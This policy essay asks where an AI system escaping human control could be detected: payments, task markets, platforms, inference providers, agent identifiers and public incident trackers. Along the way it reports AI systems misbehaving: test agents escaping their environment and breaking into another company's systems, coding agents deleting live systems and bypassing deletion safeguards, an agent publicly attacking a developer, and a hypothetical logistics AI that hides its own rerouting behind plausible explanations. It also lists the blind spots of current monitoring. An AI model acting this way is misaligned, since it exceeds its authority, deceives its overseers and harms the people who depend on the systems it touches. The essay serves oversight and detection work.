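Nearly everything an agent might want costs money, so payment accounts are the closest thing to a chokepoint after computers. Banks are much better at turning customers away than at finding criminal money later, and they did turn away many of the sellers behind junk email.

Banks and exchanges can be a useful barrier if they check identity when an account opens and respond quickly when a victim complains. Searching all payments for signs of an AI system would be much less useful, because the payments of an AI system that earns money honestly look like those of any small firm. Stricter identity checks also hurt honest people who lack documents. The World Bank estimated that about 1.4 billion adults had no account in 2021, and many of them said they lacked the necessary documents.

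Watching company registration is less effective. Identity checks don't stop real people from acting as fronts, as some of the North Korean workers' helpers did, and an agent with a willing helper may not need a company. A register of owners is poor at revealing new suspects, but it is still worth having because investigators who already suspect someone can look up what else that person controls.

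### Task markets and social platforms

A task market has information that its workers lack. It may have a record of every errand in a divided job, with times and addresses, and could look for errands that make sense only together, such as a delivery and an installation in the same empty room. Simple rules have already picked out dozens of abusive listings on RentAHuman, so basic screening would take little work and stop careless agents and ordinary fraudsters.

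Screening task markets would not stop much else. Andon Labs' agent Luna found its painters and shop assistants without a special marketplace for AI, and most plans don't require strangers to run errands. Task markets fail the first two tests for a chokepoint, but screening them costs so little that the sites should do it anyway.

Social platforms matter most when an agent is looking for its first followers. It has to contact many people who will ignore it, and a platform can detect that volume of contact. Facebook removed 691 million fake accounts in the last three months of 2023, but its owner Meta estimated that fake accounts still made up about 4% of monthly users. Facebook's enforcement catches much crude automation but can't be relied on to find ten particular accounts.

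Platforms can get more help from the people who receive the messages. Ukraine's chatbot for reporting Russian recruiters relies on people who have seen a recruitment attempt. A similar channel for reporting suspicious requests from AI systems would cost little and wouldn't require anyone to read other people's messages, but it would miss recruits who liked what they were offered.

### Private helpers and official advisers

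No institution keeps a list of the people who privately agree to help an agent. Police caught Provenzano by following parcels, and the CIA found bin Laden through his courier, but both already knew whom they were looking for and still needed years. Looking for the unknown helpers of an unknown AI system would mean watching everybody's friendships. Courts have objected to parts of Italy's 41-bis regime, even though it applies to prisoners. Similar monitoring of people who have done nothing would be far worse, and it would be useless because so few of them would be helping such a system.

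Making it easier for helpers to leave might work. The brothers who looked after bin Laden wanted to quit, and a maintenance worker's refusal ended the hoax call in Kentucky. Someone who rents a server for a persuasive chatbot and begins to worry needs a person to call who won't treat them as a criminal, though nobody knows how many would call.

Advisers to officials are much easier to watch, because there are few senior officials and the public already expects records of their work. In March 2025 New Scientist used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Those questions were harmless, but the case shows that a government can keep and release such records.

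A ministry could also check whether several people advising on one decision had relied on the same model, and ask for a second opinion from someone who hadn't. This would place almost no burden on the public. The check wouldn't reveal an adviser who speaks only to an official's family, as Joan Quigley did until a memoir exposed her. But even late discovery has some value in government, because a successor can reverse many decisions.

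### The case for watching inference providers

An AI system might do without a company or a courier, but it always has to run on a computer. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) made a detailed case for watching the computers. They wrote the paper in twelve weeks for the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, a British nonprofit. They wanted to know whether outsiders could detect an AI system that had escaped human control if they relied on open-source intelligence, which is evidence people can collect without secret access or special legal powers.

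The researchers interviewed 14 unnamed specialists in fields that included AI security, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigations. They also described two threat models, imagined opponents that help investigators decide what to look for.

The first is a power-seeking agent that escapes its developer and gathers computers, money and labour. In June 2026 Bollinger and colleagues thought that AI systems had not yet fully shown the abilities this requires. The second, which they call institutional compromise, involves an AI system that an organisation has deliberately put in charge of something important. In their example, a defence ministry's logistics system reroutes supplies according to its own assessments for six months and gives plausible explanations when asked. The rerouting is discovered only when troops run short of supplies in a war.

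Bollinger and colleagues want investigators to start with the second model because it needs no new abilities. They compare it with a December 2025 incident in which an Amazon coding agent deleted and rebuilt a live system to fix a routine bug, causing a 13-hour outage. In both cases the AI already has the access it needs, so a bank or a landlord would notice nothing.

They list 12 traces that an AI system might leave and rate how feasible each is to detect and how much it would tell an investigator:

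| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users post, showing an AI disobeying or manipulating them | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | High | High |
| Network traffic to inference providers | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies | Low, or high with regulators' access | High |
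| Purchasing records, budgets and official filings that drift from stated policy | High | Medium |
| Public code and accidentally leaked data | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Security weaknesses at companies that supply AI agents | Medium | Medium |
| Recurring habits in how agents set up websites and servers | Medium | Medium |
| Decisions that no human would be likely to make | Medium | Medium |
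| Activity that never pauses | Medium | Low |

The ratings are informed guesses. For instance, the finding about excessive thoroughness comes from interviews with three people, and nobody has tested it on a real case. Excessive thoroughness may help distinguish an AI's work from a person's, but it would help less in distinguishing a hostile agent from a helpful one, because millions of harmless AI agents are also more thorough than people.

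Bollinger and colleagues call traffic to inference providers the most reliable place to look. A few companies run most of the leading models, and an agent that uses one of these models must send the provider a request for every step of its reasoning, however many email accounts or helpers it has. One interviewee said a leading model needs at least 8 to 16 of the specialised chips called GPUs, and sometimes 72 or more, which few people have at home. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that model use costs about $75 a day for a very active agent, or roughly $27,000 a year.

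The argument is convincing about the providers themselves. A provider can see the account, the payments and usually the text of the requests, and it can stop answering them. By the three tests, it is a better chokepoint than a bank, because an agent can run for a while without money but can't run at all without a computer.

The paper is less convincing about outsiders. Bollinger and colleagues say in their summary that investigators can monitor this traffic without privileged access, but elsewhere they rate monitoring it as only moderately feasible and list it among traces that require access to a network or platform. An outsider with that access would see that a computer had contacted a provider, but not the contents of the request. Many ordinary programs now contact providers, so the contact alone means little. The phrase "single most reliable" comes from one interviewee, a cybersecurity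 director, though the paper later presents it as a finding of the interviews in general.

Bollinger and colleagues write that open sources alone are not enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The most useful evidence is in the private records of AI and cloud companies, and the people they interviewed doubted that companies would share it unless regulators made them. Bollinger and colleagues suggest starting with something like the arrangements banks use to warn each other about fraud without sharing all their customers' data.

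### How well providers have watched so far

Providers have had some success against people who misuse their models. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state, were using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It closed their accounts over the next ten days and warned the targets, but a few of the attacks had already succeeded. A bank would have had little chance of spotting the campaign, and each target saw only the attack on itself.

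Their record with autonomous AI systems is more worrying. When Bollinger and colleagues published, nobody had confirmed a case of the kind they describe. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated the incident independently.

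Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported similar incidents that summer. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, a model in each case took actions against real systems without specific authorisation. The agents were being evaluated, so one would expect closer supervision than a paying customer's agent gets, but they still reached other people's computers. In December, Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies had moved quickly to lock down their systems but that the ability to detect a loss of control had not kept pace.

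The companies also have a lot to look through. The newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by the companies' models. Most are presumably minor. But if ten of 30,000 episodes were serious attempts to gain power, an investigator choosing at random would have to read about 3,000 on average to find one.

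### What providers can't see

Inference providers can watch only the models they run. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a private machine, where Bollinger and colleagues think outside observers would see almost nothing. They cite a count of 8,608 collections of open-weight models altered to weaken their safeguards, with 43.1 million downloads in total. The altered models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals.

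One of their interviewees, a software engineer, wasn't very worried, because models that run on a computer costing less than $5,000 are "really not that smart". But a richer helper could buy a better computer. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, pointed out that open models were not far behind those of the leading companies, and that the US government could not control what other countries released.

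How useful it is to watch model providers depends on what the agent needs to do. Breaking into a well-defended network may take the best model available, and the provider can monitor how that model is used. Recruiting followers takes a much less capable model. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, was persuasive enough to shift political opinions and attract devoted supporters, and people can now download more capable models. So monitoring by providers is probably a strong check on hacking and a weaker one on persuasion, and it will become less effective against both as open models improve.

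An agent on a private machine still depends on whoever owns and runs that machine, and a private helper is the hardest intermediary to watch.

A second difficulty is that legitimate agents do the same things as hostile ones. A company's AI agent may hire freelancers, rent servers, pay invoices and write to thousands of strangers, all with its owner's approval. One interviewee told Bollinger and colleagues that trying to distinguish agents from people by their technical traces "will be futile", and advised investigators to focus on whether the results were harmful. Another, who had spent years trying to make software flag unusual activity on servers, said, "we never really succeeded at that." Lists of known attack methods had worked better, but they can't cover an attacker whose methods haven't been seen yet.

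People can also be mistaken for AI agents. Later analysis of Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents, suggested that people were running or directing a significant share of the accounts.

Much of the evidence is also in private messages. Many messaging apps encrypt conversations so that even the apps' owners can't read them. Governments could try to change that, but they would meet strong resistance. In 2022 the European Commission proposed requiring messaging services to scan for images of child abuse, a far more common and better understood crime than anything discussed here. Member governments argued about it for more than three years, then settled on a position without compulsory scanning.

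Inference providers can usually read what their users write. This makes them useful to investigators, but it also puts other users' privacy at risk, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. A provider that handled 100 million conversations a day and wrongly flagged 1% of them would flag a million innocent conversations daily. Some business customers have already arranged for providers not to keep their conversations, often for good reasons such as protecting medical records.

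People with access to surveillance can also abuse it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, includes a report that a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, used a network of licence-plate cameras to follow a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. Staff who could search everyone's chatbot conversations would have similar opportunities. Providers could reduce the risk by having software search first, recording every time an employee opens a conversation, and letting employees review only accounts that a second, different kind of check has also flagged.

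### Identifiers for AI agents

Website operators and retailers increasingly want to know which programs are visiting their sites. Since July 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which uses websites on people's behalf, has attached a cryptographic signature to its requests so sites can confirm where they came from. Cloudflare, a company that shields many websites from unwanted traffic, supports the same method. Visa's scheme for letting agents shop with a customer's card builds on it.

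An identifier of this kind proves that an agent comes from a particular company, but not that its task is harmless, and an agent without one may simply be old or badly made. Identifiers could still reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose that 990,000 of the million accounts in the earlier example carried reliable identifiers and the payment company could safely set them aside. Testing the other 10,000 would produce about 100 false alarms and ten real ones, which is as good as a second independent check.

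That calculation assumes that no hostile agent has a valid identifier. An AI system installed by a ministry, as in the logistics example, would have one. Identifiers are therefore more useful against unknown agents than against trusted systems that have started doing something other than their assigned work. After a harmful request, an investigator could also use the identifier to find the account responsible and ask the provider to close that account.

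Some laws try to make AI identifiable to people as well as to websites. Since 2019 California has forbidden anyone to sell something or influence a vote with a bot that hides what it is. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design their systems so that people know when they are dealing with AI, a duty that was due to apply from August 2026. Honest agents should be easier to recognise when the companies behind them intend to obey these rules. If people come to expect disclosure, they may also become more suspicious of a correspondent who avoids saying whether they are an AI.

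The burden of requiring identification will depend on what happens to people who can't or won't identify themselves. A site that refused every visitor without a signature would shut out ordinary people along with hostile agents, unless it asked unsigned visitors to prove they were human. That seems far too much to ask of someone reading a newspaper, but people already do more to open a bank account.

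### Checks on customers who rent computers

Banks must identify their customers, but companies that rent out computers generally don't have to. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who used their machines to train very large AI models. Two years later the department had not issued a final rule. The proposal was mainly aimed at foreign hackers and rival states, so it would have done little about an American customer acting for an AI system.

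Some AI companies have introduced their own checks. Since April 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations that want to build software on certain advanced models to have someone show a government identity document. But in June 2026 Bollinger and colleagues still described commercial models as accessible under a pseudonym. Checks by one company also do little to stop a customer who can get a similar model from another.

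A general rule would probably be worth having for customers who rent enough chips to run a leading model for months. They are far fewer than bank customers, they spend large sums, and most are companies used to paperwork. A student who rents one machine for an afternoon should not face the same process. A rule with a high threshold would miss small agents, but it would apply to the kind of growing population that Karnofsky worries about, since every extra copy needs computing power.

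Like a bank's check, the provider's identity check would establish only that a real person or company had agreed to be the customer, and would give the provider someone to contact. It would work best alongside a check that doesn't depend on identity papers, such as asking what the machines are for and looking again if their use changes sharply.

### Public incident tracking

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which looks for AI systems that act against their users' wishes. The UK AI Security Institute funds the observatory, which relies on reports that users post on X, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). Bollinger and colleagues rank this method among the most promising, but their expert adviser, Tommy Shaffer Shane, helped develop it, so their ranking is not independent.

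In *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), software searches X for posts that mention AI and possible misbehaviour and that include a screenshot or a link to a conversation. It screens the posts, scores them out of nine for the strength of the evidence, and merges reports of the same event. Anything that scores at least five counts as an incident.

A review of 183,420 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026 found 698 incidents, about one for every 260 transcripts. They included cases of deception and cases in which an AI openly ignored an instruction, and none was catastrophic. In one incident, an agent published an attack on a software developer who had rejected its code. Coding agents also bypassed safeguards against deleting files.

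The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing misbehaving AI rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion can't easily explain the whole increase. Greater use of AI agents might. The researchers couldn't rule that out because they couldn't count how many agents were running or how much work they did. If people used agents five times as much, the same rate of misbehaviour would produce five times as many incidents.

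The Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, and 1,664 so far that year, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The headline gives July's rise as 93.76%, but the increase from 158 to 306 works out to 93.67%.

These reports are good evidence of what AI systems sometimes do, and they come from real use rather than artificial tests. They are less suited to catching a system that is quietly gaining power, because a user has to notice the behaviour, recognise it as wrong and post it in public. Someone who thinks a generous online friend is human has no reason to report an AI incident.

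Other trackers are broader but slower. The AI Incident Database had reached entry 1,697 by September 2026, though many of its entries, like the one about the licence-plate cameras, have nothing to do with an AI escaping control. The OECD runs a monitor that gives policymakers evidence about harm from AI. Its entry on the July figures, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), summarises the Observatory's count, so it doesn't independently confirm it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that such databases rely heavily on news stories and can take weeks or months to add a report, while an emergency might need a response within hours.

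The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has tried to turn scattered incidents into a warning scale in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. Level 0 means that nobody has seen signs of trouble, and level 1 means that signs have appeared only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same problem. The institute put the incidents of summer 2026 at level 2.

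A warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. Generous and colleagues described a powerful AI outside human control as a blind spot in defence planning, which focuses on human enemies. Gruetzemacher (2026) found very little research on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control, and proposed a plan for containing it and keeping essential services running. Bollinger and colleagues noted that nothing currently commits a government or company to investigate reports sent to incident databases.
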